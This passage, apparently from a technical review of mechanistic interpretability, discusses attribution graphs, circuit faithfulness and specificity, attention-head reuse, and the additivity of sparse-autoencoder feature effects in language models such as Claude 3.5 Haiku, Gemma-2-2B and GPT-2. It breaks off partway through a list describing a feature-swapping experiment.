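Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic extended transcoders to whole models. Each feature in their cross-layer transcoder reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained versions with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024.

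If the transcoder takes the place of every MLP, the result is what they call a replacement model. They compared the largest one with the 18-layer model on tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The two had the same top prediction half of the time. A replacement that differs so often can't explain a particular answer, so the researchers make a more accurate version for each prompt:

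1. They run the original model and record its attention patterns, which specify how strongly each token attends to each earlier one, and the factors by which it rescales the residual stream.
2. They fix both at these values in the replacement model.
3. They add error terms that make up the difference between the transcoder's output and that of the MLPs.

This local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original only because the error terms correct for any differences. The matching output is therefore not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

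Holding the attention patterns and rescaling factors fixed makes the direct connections linear, so the total input to a feature, before its threshold, is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. An attribution graph shows these contributions as connections leading from the prompt to the predicted token.

The full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. The researchers therefore score each node by the strength of all its paths to the output and remove the lowest-scoring nodes. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained share of behaviour by 20%. Since hundreds of nodes may remain, the researchers group similar features by hand and treat each group as one part.

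The researchers examined twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. The apparently single part that promotes "during" is a group of features for different contexts, and larger transcoders divide it more finely. A graph can therefore have a simple structure at the level of groups while its individual features are much less reusable.

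### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it might first identify the state and then its capital.

The graph shows both a two-step route to the answer and a shortcut that skips the intermediate step. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate others that promote the names of capitals. The Texas features and the capital-name features together activate features that promote "Austin".

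The researchers then tested the graph in the original model. They had chosen the groups and their labels beforehand, so they could not adjust their interpretation to fit the results. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features that promote naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features that promote naming a capital but left the Texas features largely unchanged.

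In the most convincing test, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", which shows that the intermediate step matters and that the rest of the circuit can work with a different state. This swap comes closer to recombination than the shared features in the grammar circuits do, because one part changed while the others stayed the same. But the behaviour was not new, since the model had surely learned that Sacramento is the capital of California. The researchers sometimes had to activate features for places other than US states more strongly, which suggests that the parts are not fully interchangeable.

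Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel routes. One works out that the last digit is 5, another estimates the size of the sum, and the two combine to give 95. Suppressing the features for the last digit of either number disrupted the last-digit route but left the other mostly intact, as expected if the routes are separate. The exact errors were harder to predict. When the 6 was suppressed, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should give an answer ending in 2, since 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91.

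These examples are not a representative sample. Lindsey and colleagues say that they gained satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of what the model does. They present the examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist, and do not claim that those mechanisms are common. The one-quarter estimate depends on which prompts they chose and what they counted as satisfying.

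### Do the graphs predict what the original model does?

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs on a larger scale by ablating features in the original model and measuring the effect on later features. The strength of the paths between two features in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, so the graphs are a good guide to which features affect which others.

The graphs are less reliable over several steps. When the researchers made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model, the effects one layer later were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew with each further layer, and the sizes of the effects diverged much more than their directions. Short links in a graph are therefore more reliable than long chains, which is a problem for serial composition because explaining a complex behaviour usually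 requires a long chain.

The interventions in the case studies were also quite lenient tests. The researchers mostly changed whole groups of features and checked whether the effects went in the right direction. They typically tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They also set features to negative values, such as minus the original activation, which features can't take in normal use. This is a stronger edit than an ablation and moves the model's activations further from those that ordinary text produces.

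Lindsey and colleagues also note that their interventions hold the edited layers at chosen values, which guarantees that any direct effects on features within those layers match the graph. They therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. By that standard, the change from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is much stronger evidence than the weakening of an intermediate feature.

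### What the graphs leave out

Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph can show what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It doesn't show the important step, that the model attends to "Sally" because it followed an earlier "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question, the graph likewise doesn't show how the model identified the correct answer.

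Later in 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues) introduced a way to explain attention patterns by interactions between features and to add these explanations to the graphs. Attention depends on how well the token that receives information matches the token that supplies it, so it is natural to explain it with pairs of features, one at each token. The original method left these pairs out partly because the number of possible pairs is enormous.

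Graphs also omit inactive features, which matters when a behaviour occurs because one feature has suppressed another. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, we need to know why the "can't answer" features are off, but by default they don't appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person.

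Error terms can hide a computation altogether. When someone asked for malicious software in deliberately garbled spelling, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to the request.

Even the number of steps in a chain depends partly on the method. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. In a graph made with a cross-layer transcoder, these were replaced by features in the first layer that write to many later layers. The average path was 3.7 steps in the first graph and 2.3 in the second. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it is less accurate if the original model builds up the signal layer by layer.

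Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, hosts replications and extensions of this work by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. The software package *circuit-tracer* computes the graphs for any model that has trained transcoders and lets users test them by intervention. This makes it much easier for outsiders to check the case studies, including on prompts the original researchers did not choose.

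### When a circuit misses the most important feature

Circuits that come from averages can fail on individual prompts, as in the task of naming a word's first letter, which Chanin and colleagues used to study feature absorption. The prompt gives a few examples, such as "Tartan has the first letter: T", and ends with a word that starts with "E".

At layer 5 of a Gemma model with two billion parameters, two GemmaScope features have estimated effects on the answer "E" about ten times those of any other feature, averaged over 5,000 prompts for this task. A small circuit would naturally keep these two and ablate the rest, so on about 20% of the prompts it would remove the feature with the largest effect.

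The missing features don't resemble the main ones either. Only 6% of them had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with one of the two main features, compared with nearly a quarter of all features. Random directions in a space of this size would also give about a quarter, so searching for directions similar to the main features would not find the missing ones.

The missing features might be specific to particular words and have absorbed the first letter, or they might be backups that take over when the main ones are weak. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. It also relies on gradient estimates, and it assumes what the circuit would contain without building one, so it doesn't show how often such a circuit would give the wrong answer.

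### How well do features control the choice of a name?

If features are the parts a circuit uses, changing a few should be enough to change a specific piece of information. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) tested this in GPT-2 small on the task that Munigety later used, in which the model has to choose Mary over John as the person who receives a book. Earlier research had identified the attention heads that produce the answer, so features could be compared with a good alternative.

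The alternative was a set of supervised directions. The researchers labeled each sentence with the name that is the right answer, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. The direction for each value of a label was the average activation over all sentences with that value, minus the overall average. To change the right answer from "Mary" to "Anna", they subtracted the direction for Mary and added the one for Anna.

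They compared each edit with the result of inserting the actual activations from a sentence with the new name. Edits that removed only one supervised direction and added one gave the same prediction more than 80% of the time. The information is therefore present in a form that simple edits can change.

Sparse autoencoders did worse on the same test. The researchers trained some on sentences from the task and others on general web text. For each prompt, they used a search to choose which features to remove and which to add, regardless of the features' labels.

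- Autoencoders trained on the task could change the order of the names, and to a small extent the right answer, with up to six features.
- Autoencoders trained on general text often needed changes to 32 or more features before the effect was statistically significant. Some of these edits replaced nearly the whole reconstruction.

The researchers also trained autoencoders on the task with directions fixed at random values. These performed much worse than the normal ones trained on the task, so learning good directions clearly helped. But they did about as well as the autoencoders trained on general text, which are the kind that researchers normally use to study language models. (The comparison is not entirely fair, because the random directions had the advantage of task-specific training.)

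Part of the problem is that autoencoders can miss information that the model uses. In one attention head, the right answer and the repeated name mattered about equally for the output, but the autoencoders learned clear features only for the right answer. The activations for the right answer were slightly larger. When the researchers shrank them, the autoencoders learned more features for the repeated name. Training rewards a feature for how much of the activation it reconstructs, so an autoencoder can fail to learn features for a signal that is useful but slightly weaker.

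This result calls for caution because Makelov and colleagues did not tune their autoencoders thoroughly, and better ones might do well. The search also chose the features that brought the activation closest to its target, which may not be the ones that most affect the output. For changes to the repeated name, the test was hardly informative, because the unedited model often made the same prediction as the ideally edited one. Still, the supervised directions gave much better control in the same model on the same task, so the model can't be the reason for the failure.

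### What faithfulness leaves untested

A faithfulness score is an average over prompts, so it can hide failures on some of them. If the effect is equally large on every prompt, a circuit would score 0.8 whether it reproduced 80% of the effect on every prompt or the full effect on 80% of prompts and nothing on the rest. Only the first circuit could be a good description of how the model handles every prompt, and the "starts with E" results suggest that the second is a real possibility. Reporting the spread of scores across prompts would help distinguish them.

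A circuit can also score high on faithfulness because it leaves out parts that matter. The verb circuits include nodes that push the model towards the wrong verb. Removing these nodes raises the metric, which can offset the loss of helpful nodes or even bring faithfulness above 1. The score then measures how well the circuit performs the task rather than how closely it follows the model.

The baseline also limits what a circuit explains. Because Marks and colleagues use mean ablation here, the empty circuit probably retains information shared by all the prompts, including that a verb should come next. The circuit explains how the model chooses between "has" and "have", but not how it predicts that a verb comes next.

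Most importantly for serial composition, the faithfulness score doesn't test the connections. The researchers ablate the nodes outside the circuit, but the nodes inside it can still affect one another, whether or not the circuit shows a connection between them. Deleting all the arrows from the diagram, or drawing them between the wrong features, wouldn't change the score. Testing the arrows requires cutting individual connections, or changing one feature and checking that the next one responds as predicted. The experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku do this for groups of features in a few selected examples.

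Faithfulness also does not measure specificity. Keeping the features for verb agreement and ablating everything else shows that they are enough for that task, but they might also be enough for several unrelated tasks.

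## Does a feature circuit belong to one task?

A circuit can be faithful to one task and still consist of parts that every task needs. Li and Subramani tested for this by removing each of six tasks' circuits and measuring the damage to every task. They built circuits from features in only one model, Gemma-2-2B, and these circuits were partly task-specific. On four of the tasks, removing the task's own circuit did two to four times as much damage as removing another task's. On the other two, removing the task's own circuit did no more damage than removing random features.

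### Measuring consistency and specificity

The six tasks are two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, choosing the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John, and three sets of multiple-choice questions. One set is about the colours of objects in a passage, and the other two are the easy and hard science questions from a benchmark called ARC.

The main experiments use five models with two to four billion parameters. They compare circuits of whole components (attention heads and MLPs) with circuits of single neurons. For each of 1,000 examples per task, Li and Subramani scored every unit with a gradient method and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of the example circuits. Consistency is then a matter of how much of each example's circuit the task's circuit covers:

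reuse = average over examples of (units in both circuits / units in the example's circuit)

If an example's circuit has 20 units and 5 of them are also in the task's circuit, reuse for that example is 25%. When reuse is low, the task's circuit leaves out most of the units that mattered on a typical example.

As before, necessity compares removing the task's circuit with removing a random control, and the specificity gap is the accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit minus the average accuracy lost by removing another task's circuit. Suppose a model gets 80% of a task's questions right, and 32% without the task's own circuit, a loss of 48 points. When the circuits of the other five tasks are removed one at a time, it gets 32%, 32%, 72%, 72% and 72%. The losses of 48, 48, 8, 8 and 8 points average 24, so the gap is 48 − 24 = 24 points, or 30% of the original accuracy.

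### Whole components and single neurons

These are the results across the five models, for two ways of scoring the units:

| Units | Scoring method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Components | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
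| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

In component circuits, mostly the same heads and MLPs matter on every example of a task, but they aren't specific to that task. Removing another task's circuit hurts performance about as much as removing the task's own. Removing a neuron circuit mostly harms its own task, but the neurons that matter vary between examples, and the circuit contains only a small part of those that matter on any one example.

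Component circuits overlap heavily, even for tasks as different as addition and science questions. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits share 17 components, 14 of which are MLPs. One of the three shared attention heads sends 76% of its attention, averaged over the tasks, to the marker at the start of the text. Another sends about as much to the body of the prompt, often to the digits in an addition problem or the names in a sentence. These look like general-purpose components. Even components that belong to only one of two tasks' circuits are rarely specific to that task. Addition is an exception. Removing the components exclusive to its circuit eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks.

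In Gemma-2-2B, using whole MLPs and attention heads as the units almost guarantees that circuits will lack specificity. The model has only 26 MLPs and 208 attention heads, so a circuit made of the top 10% has 24 components. With integrated gradients, 20 or more of these are MLPs on average for every task. Each circuit therefore contains most of the model's MLPs, and removing them would ruin performance on almost any task. Relevance patching selects more attention heads in this model, and the gap rises to 13 points.

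Specificity also depends on circuit size. When Li and Subramani kept the top 30% of neurons for each example instead of the top 10%, the gap for neuron circuits fell from 29 to 18 points.

### Feature circuits in Gemma-2-2B

Features might be expected to combine the strengths of both units, because they are finer than components and often easier to interpret than neurons. To find out, Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with GemmaScope features from the residual stream after each layer:

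| | Components | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | 91–100% | 9.4% on average | 17.3% on average |
| Mean specificity gap (share of original accuracy) | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |
| Average size of a task's circuit | about 23 | 2,242 | 226 |

Feature circuits are about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. Most of the difference in reuse comes from addition, where reuse is 41% for features and 4% for neurons. Without addition, average reuse is roughly 13% for features and 10% for neurons. Feature reuse is between 2% and 5% on the logic task and both sets of science questions, so the features that matter on these tasks change almost completely from one example to the next.

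Feature circuits are also a tenth of the size of neuron circuits, but much of the difference comes from how the experiment selects units. Most features receive no score on a given example, so the top 10% of scored features is only about 1,100 to 3,100 features, while the top 10% of neurons is about 24,000. Still, ablating 226 features does about as much damage as ablating 2,242 neurons. But a residual stream feature can summarise the output of many earlier neurons, so counting units doesn't show which description is simpler.

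The main limitation of these results is that they come from one model and one collection of autoencoders. A different family of autoencoders can change the effect of an ablation several-fold, as the experiments on single-word features showed. Li and Subramani also tried GemmaScope autoencoders with four times as many features on three tasks. Reuse stayed the same on two tasks and fell slightly on the third, addition, so low reuse isn't limited to one autoencoder size.

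The scoring method affects which units end up in a circuit more than it affects the overall pattern. On Gemma-2-2B, the specificity gaps from integrated gradients and relevance patching had a correlation of 0.87. But across the five models, the neuron circuits that the two methods found for the same task shared only 16% of their combined neurons. We can therefore be more confident that fine-grained circuits are partly task-specific than that any particular unit belongs in one.

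### Why removing the shared features doesn't change the name

Removing the 256 features in the circuit for a name-choosing task left Gemma-2-2B's accuracy at 100%. But when Li and Subramani removed the top 10% of features for each example separately, the log-probability of the right name fell by between 12 and 20. A fall of 12 cuts the probability by a factor of more than 160,000, so the model does use features to choose the name.

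Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. This fits Munigety's finding that GPT-2 small has separate features for particular names. A feature for "Mary" can't appear in half of the example circuits if only a few of the sentences contain that name.

The two ablations aren't directly comparable, though. One removes 256 features and the other more than a thousand, and accuracy can stay at 100% while the log-probability falls a good deal. The explanation also needs refining, because the shared features must respond to something about the names, perhaps their order or which one is repeated. The altered prompts keep the template and change only which name is the right answer, so a feature that encoded only the template would have the same activation on the original and altered prompts and receive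 no score.

The order of the names does matter in other models. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), the circuits for individual prompts cluster by whether the repeated name comes first or second at the start of the sentence. GPT-2 uses different circuits for the two orders, and one attention head has the same function in both but receives different signals. If half of the prompts had each order, a feature that mattered for only one order could easily miss the 50% threshold, even if it mattered on nearly every prompt with that order. Low reuse might then reflect two or three variants of a circuit rather than a new circuit for every example.

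Circuits can also contain different parts and still work similarly. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares circuits found on prompts whose words come from different frequency bands. The circuits transferred well to one another's prompts, with an efficiency of 0.81 to 0.99. The paper also reports a test on small models trained to have two separate routes to an answer. Transfer was high within a route but fell between routes, so the test can detect real differences. A similar test for features would find a circuit on sentences with one set of names and remove it on sentences with another.

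### How much do different tasks share?

The average gap across the six tasks is 28.3%, but two of them, choosing names and true-or-false logic, had no gap. Gemma-2-2B had little accuracy to lose on the logic task. The average gap for the other four tasks is about 42%.

On those four tasks, however, removing another task's circuit still reduced accuracy by 26–31% of its original level. Removing the task's own circuit reduced accuracy to zero on addition and by 55–72% on the multiple-choice tasks. Removing a circuit to disable one of these abilities would therefore substantially impair the others.

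Some of this damage may not come from shared features. Addition lost all its accuracy without its own circuit, but its necessity was at most 0.75, so removing the same number of random features must have lowered its accuracy by at least 25%. Removing other tasks' circuits may therefore harm addition no more than removing random features does. For the multiple-choice tasks, the same calculation gives a loss of at most 15% from removing random features. Removing other tasks' circuits reduced their accuracy by about twice that or more, which suggests that these tasks depend on some of the same features.

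Circuit size complicates this comparison, because Li and Subramani match the size of the random control to that of the task's own circuit but don't match the sizes of different tasks' circuits. In Gemma-2-2B, the neuron circuit for hard science questions has about 170 neurons, while the one for colour questions has about 6,900. If the feature circuits vary as much, the specificity gap will make large circuits look more specific than they are and small ones less specific.

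The average over the other five tasks can also hide a simple structure. In the worked example, two of the other circuits did as much damage as the task's own, and three did very little. We would expect this if three multiple-choice tasks shared a module for choosing an answer and the other tasks didn't use it. If all five circuits had each done 24 points of damage, the gap would have been the same, but the model would have looked much less modular. The neuron circuits may be grouped this way, since those for easy and hard science questions overlap by 35–56% and no other pair overlaps by more than 19%. The full table of damage by circuit and task would show whether feature circuits form such groups.

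When two tasks have the same answer format, it is hard to tell which computations they share. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports attention heads that affect both a symbolic task and a version of it in ordinary language. Both tasks require a yes-or-no answer, so the heads might weigh the evidence in both or only help produce the answer.

### Features for stories

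Story features show a similar partial specificity. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) looked for features that activate more strongly the more a text resembles a story, and found 695 in GPT-2 small, 2,529 in Gemma-2-2B and 1,211 in Llama-3.1-8B.

Removing these features lowered accuracy at choosing the right ending for an English story by 9.1 points in Gemma and 6.4 in Llama, compared with removing random features. On science questions, removing them lowered accuracy no more than removing random features did. The random sets are a weak control because Liu and colleagues drew them from all features, including inactive ones. The contrast between stories and science questions is better evidence of specificity.

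The specificity largely disappears when we look at smaller groups. Liu and colleagues divided the features by the aspect of a story that their activation tracked most closely: its characters (agency), its sequence of events, or its world. They removed each group while the model wrote stories, then had other language models rate the results from 1 to 5. The average changes for Llama were:

| Features removed | Agency | Events | World |
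|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (416) | −2.38 | −2.02 | −1.57 |
| Events (414) | −0.99 | −1.59 | −0.91 |
| World (381) | −0.45 | −0.64 | −0.44 |

The table's rows show that removing agency features harms agency most, and removing event features harms events most. But the events column shows that removing agency features harms events more than removing event features does, which fails Shallice's requirement for a double dissociation. The groups are nearly equal in size, so the number of features doesn't explain the result. A story with no characters may have few events to put in order, in which case even separate modules would give an uneven table.

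### Reuse as a form of modularity

Well-designed systems reuse their parts, so the overlap between tasks that has so far counted against modularity may be compatible with it. A sorting function is still a module if a program calls it from a hundred places. Li and Subramani acknowledge that the overlap could be reuse of this kind, and suggest that such reuse might help models generalise.

The best-known example concerns attention heads. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In one, the model chooses between two names. In the other, the prompt lists three objects and their colours, and the model names the colour of one.

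On the names task, some heads detect that a name has occurred twice. Inhibition heads then steer later "mover" heads away from the repeated name, and the mover heads copy the one that remains. On the colours task, the circuit first detects that the object in the question appeared earlier, and it ends with many of the same mover heads. In between, it uses content-gathering heads, which steer the mover heads towards what to copy, instead of inhibition heads. Of the 32 heads that are among the most important for either task, 25 (78%) are important for both.

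Li and Subramani object that overlap of this kind can't distinguish a shared algorithm from parts that every task needs. Two results from Merullo and colleagues address this objection. First, the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to compare numbers has essentially no overlap with its names circuit, so not every pair of tasks shares heads. Second, they intervened on the colours task, where the model was right only 49.6% of the time and the inhibition heads were active but sent a noisy signal. Making four heads behave as they do on the names task raised accuracy to 93.7% and changed the later heads as expected from the names circuit. This is strong evidence, beyond the overlap itself, that the heads interact in the same way on both tasks.

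The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Merullo and colleagues traced connections between attention heads only and compared the top 2% of heads, whereas MLPs make up much of Li and Subramani's component circuits. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) also finds heads that are specific to kinds of task. On average, 73% of the heads that represent a task are the same whether the prompt gives instructions or examples. Similar tasks share many of these heads, while unrelated tasks often use different ones. Even a shared head may produce a different output for each task, so it doesn't always have the same function.

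### Features that recur across in-context tasks

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* looks for reusable parts among features. It uses three kinds of autoencoder at one layer of Gemma-2-2B and four tasks in which the model has to follow a pattern in the prompt:

- copying the word that followed an earlier sequence
- giving the label that the prompt has assigned to certain words
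- applying a rule about invented categories
- translating a word after seeing examples

For each task, the study selected features that were active just before the answer on at least 90% of prompts. This left between 4 and 78 of about 65,000 features, depending on the task and the autoencoder. With the TopK autoencoder, four of the five copying features were also among the nine labelling features, an overlap of 0.40. The largest overlap with the ReLU autoencoder was 0.13, so how much the tasks appear to share depends on the autoencoder.

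Removing each task's features had the following effects on accuracy, which was 100% beforehand because the study used only prompts that the model answered correctly. The figures in brackets are averages for random sets of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly their features were active:

| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7% (98.3%) | 65.1% (95.7%) | 64.3% (95.8%) |
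| Labelling | 76.5% (93.4%) | 18.4% (93.6%) | 19.9% (94.7%) |
| Applying a rule | 71.3% (94.4%) | 47.1% (95.7%) | 17.9% (92.1%) |
| Translation | 89.9% (98.7%) | 72.9% (98.2%) | 66.0% (97.5%) |

Matryoshka BatchTopK is a variant of BatchTopK. The removals did more damage than the controls in every case. The largest difference was for labelling with TopK, the nine-feature result mentioned earlier. The model therefore depends heavily on a few features that are active on nearly every prompt.

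These results are compatible with the low reuse in Li and Subramani's circuits. Their circuits average 226 features across 26 layers, or about nine per layer, which is similar to the numbers here. A small set of features can recur on most examples and be necessary for the task, yet make up only a small part of each example's circuit.

The recurring features also seem to support operations rather than particular answers. A feature that helps with copying should raise the logit of whichever word is being copied. The pattern of logit effects could be described for 80 of the study's 239 selected features, and for 74 of those the effects had no simple shared direction. We would expect this from a general copying feature, but a feature with many unrelated effects could look the same.

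None of the recurring features was among those the study selected for recalling a city's country. The selection methods may have produced this apparent separation between following patterns and recalling facts. The study chose the country features by transferring activations from a prompt about one city to a prompt about another. Transferring a feature's activation changes nothing if it is the same on both prompts, so this method tends to miss the constantly active features that the other method is meant to find.

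The evidence for reusable modules is also incomplete because the study removed each task's features only while the model performed that task. A more informative experiment would remove the four features shared by copying and labelling, then test all four tasks and factual recall. If copying and labelling failed but recall still worked, the shared features would be good candidates for a reusable module. If recall failed too, they would be more like the MLPs that every task needs.

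## Can the joint effect of several features be predicted from their separate effects?

Adding up the separate effects of a language model's strongest features predicts their joint effect quite well at one late layer. Ma and colleagues found that additive models explained about 92–98% of the variation in six behaviours. When they steered a model with features from sixteen layers, additive effects explained only 36%. Groups of features can also be recombined to some extent, so that the model responds to a question about China with the answer for Nigeria, but these answers are mostly ones the model already knew.

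### Why separate effects may not add up

The decoder is linear, but the later layers of the model are not. Suppose two features contribute a and b to a later neuron's input, and each contribution is 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is not. Depending on its weights and bias, the neuron can produce any of the three rules from the earlier toy case:

- ReLU(a + b) is additive.
- ReLU(a + b − 1) is an AND.
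- 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) is an OR.

The features and the decoder are the same in all three cases, so we can't tell from the autoencoder alone which rule the model follows.

### The SAE Additivity Residual

Ma and colleagues therefore measure additivity at the model's output. For each prompt, they choose the 16 most strongly active features at one layer and token position. They keep a random subset of these, remove the others, and record a response such as the difference between two logits. The error term and the weaker features stay in place. Sixteen features have 65,536 possible subsets, so the team samples 384, fits a model to 256 of them and tests it on the other 128.

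The simplest model gives each feature one fixed effect and adds up the effects of the features that remain. The SAE Additivity Residual (SAR) is the share of the variation that the best such model misses:

SAR = mean squared error of the best additive model / variance of the response

With two features, we can calculate this by hand. Let g be the response, and let each feature stay with probability 1/2. The interaction between the features is:

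Δ = g(both) − g(A only) − g(B only) + g(neither)

The best additive model is wrong by Δ/4, up or down, on each of the four subsets, so its mean squared error is Δ²/16. The three rules then give:

| Rule | Both | A only | B only | Neither | Variance | Δ | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/16 | 1 | 1/3 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3/16 | −1 | 1/3 |

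For AND, the mean response is 1/4 and the variance is 1/4 − 1/16 = 3/16, so SAR is (1/16)/(3/16) = 1/3. OR has the same variance and an interaction of the same size, so its SAR is also 1/3. We therefore need the sign of Δ to tell whether both features are required or either one is enough.

SAR can be low even when some features interact strongly. Suppose that 14 of the 16 features each add 1 to the response and the other two follow the AND rule. The variance is 14 × 1/4 + 3/16, or about 3.69, so SAR is only 0.0625/3.69 = 0.017, even though the effect of each feature in the AND pair depends completely on the other. With three such pairs and ten additive features, SAR would be only 0.061.

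The best additive model also differs from the sum of single-feature ablations. For both AND and OR, it gives each feature an effect of 1/2 and correctly predicts that removing both lowers the response by 1. But a researcher who removes one feature at a time from the intact model will measure an effect of 1 for each feature under AND and 0 for each under OR. Adding these effects predicts a joint loss of 2 under AND and 0 under OR, when the real loss is 1 in both cases. On the same scale as SAR, the error of these predictions is 4/3, which is worse than guessing the average response every time. A low SAR therefore shows that a good additive description exists, but researchers may have to remove many features at once to find it.

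### Learned features and rotated ones

The main experiments test six behaviours in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B: copying a name, subject–verb agreement, choosing a pronoun, recalling a fact, comparing numbers, and choosing between two names, as in the Mary and John sentences. The median SAR ranges from 0.015 for choosing between names in Mistral to 0.082 for pronouns in Llama. Additive effects explain most of the variation, although a few strongly dependent pairs could produce residuals this large.

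Ma and colleagues tested whether the later layers are so close to linear that any set of directions would work as well as the learned features. They rotated the 16 contributions within the space they span, which made each new part a mixture of the old ones but left the total unchanged. The learned features had a lower median SAR than the rotated ones in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral, the median was 0.022 for the learned features and 0.120 for the rotated ones. But the advantage was sometimes negligible. For comparing numbers in the same model, the medians were 0.065 and 0.066.

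The random edits have the same average size and the same spread in each direction for both sets of parts, which makes the comparison fair in one important respect. But an ordinary subset leaves each feature at its actual activation or at zero, while a rotated subset leaves it negative or above its actual activation about a third of the time. Part of the gap may therefore come from the model's response to unusual activations. Even so, the comparison is good evidence that the learned directions matter for how effects combine, which accurate reconstruction could not have shown.

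Adding a term for each of the 120 pairs of features further raised the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the test subsets in all 18 combinations, from an average of 0.978 to 0.996. Replacing the pairs with 120 randomly chosen triples gave worse rankings every time, so the improvement isn't just due to the extra parameters.

Despite these very high correlations, the additive and pairwise models sometimes fail to predict whether removing a set of features raises or lowers the response compared with the intact language model. Averaged over the 18 combinations, the additive model got the direction wrong for 9% of subsets and the pairwise model for 5%.

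### Additivity within a layer and across layers

Feature effects are usually closer to additive in later layers. For copying in Mistral, the median SAR fell from 0.177 at layer 8 to 0.020 at layer 24, and it fell in eight of the nine detailed comparisons between an early and a late layer. It also fell in eight of nine for the rotated features, so part of the trend comes from having fewer layers left to run. At the last layer of Pythia-70M, SAR for copying was 0.0007, but almost any features would have nearly additive effects there because so little computation remains.

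Llama is an exception. For copying, SAR was 0.045 at layer 21, which the main experiments use, but 0.256 at layer 27. For comparing numbers, it was 0.056 at layer 21 and 0.215 at layer 27. The main results for Llama therefore come from a favourable layer, and researchers can't assume that effects will add equally well at other layers.

The experiment can't test serial composition because all 16 features are at the same layer and position, so none can cause another. In the "Austin" example, removing the Dallas features already weakens the Texas features, so removing both groups should do less damage than the sum of the separate losses. For this reason, the effects of features in a chain will often not add up, even if SAR is close to zero within every layer.

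Sixteen features is also few for a circuit. In Gemma-3 1B, SAR for comparing numbers rose from 0.046 with 6 features to 0.087 with 20. Li and Subramani's feature circuits are far larger and span many layers, so a result for the 16 strongest features at one position may not apply to them.

Effects were much less additive in the only experiment that combined features from different layers. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering features for Llama-3.1 8B, each from a different layer, and added their directions to the model in 1,024 combinations. They measured accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. An additive model left 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.587 with the actual accuracies. Adding terms for interactions between pairs of features raised the correlation to 0.779 but still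 left 39% of the variation unexplained. In four of the benchmark's 14 subject areas, including law and mathematics, these terms made the predicted ranking worse.

Interactions between layers are a plausible reason, but the experiment also differs from the main one in other ways. It adds directions instead of removing existing contributions, which can push activations outside their normal range. It also measures accuracy, which changes only when one answer overtakes another, so the effects on accuracy could be non-additive even if the effects on every logit were additive. Repeating the experiment with the same features and a logit difference as the response would show how much of the residual comes from the accuracy measure.

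### Swapping China for Nigeria

Recombination, the reuse of parts in new combinations, requires more than additivity. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, tested this by swapping groups of features in Gemma-2-2B. They used questions that combine a concept with a relation, such as China with "capital city". There were three sets of questions:

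- the capital, currency and main language of 10 countries
- translations of 11 English words into Spanish, French and German
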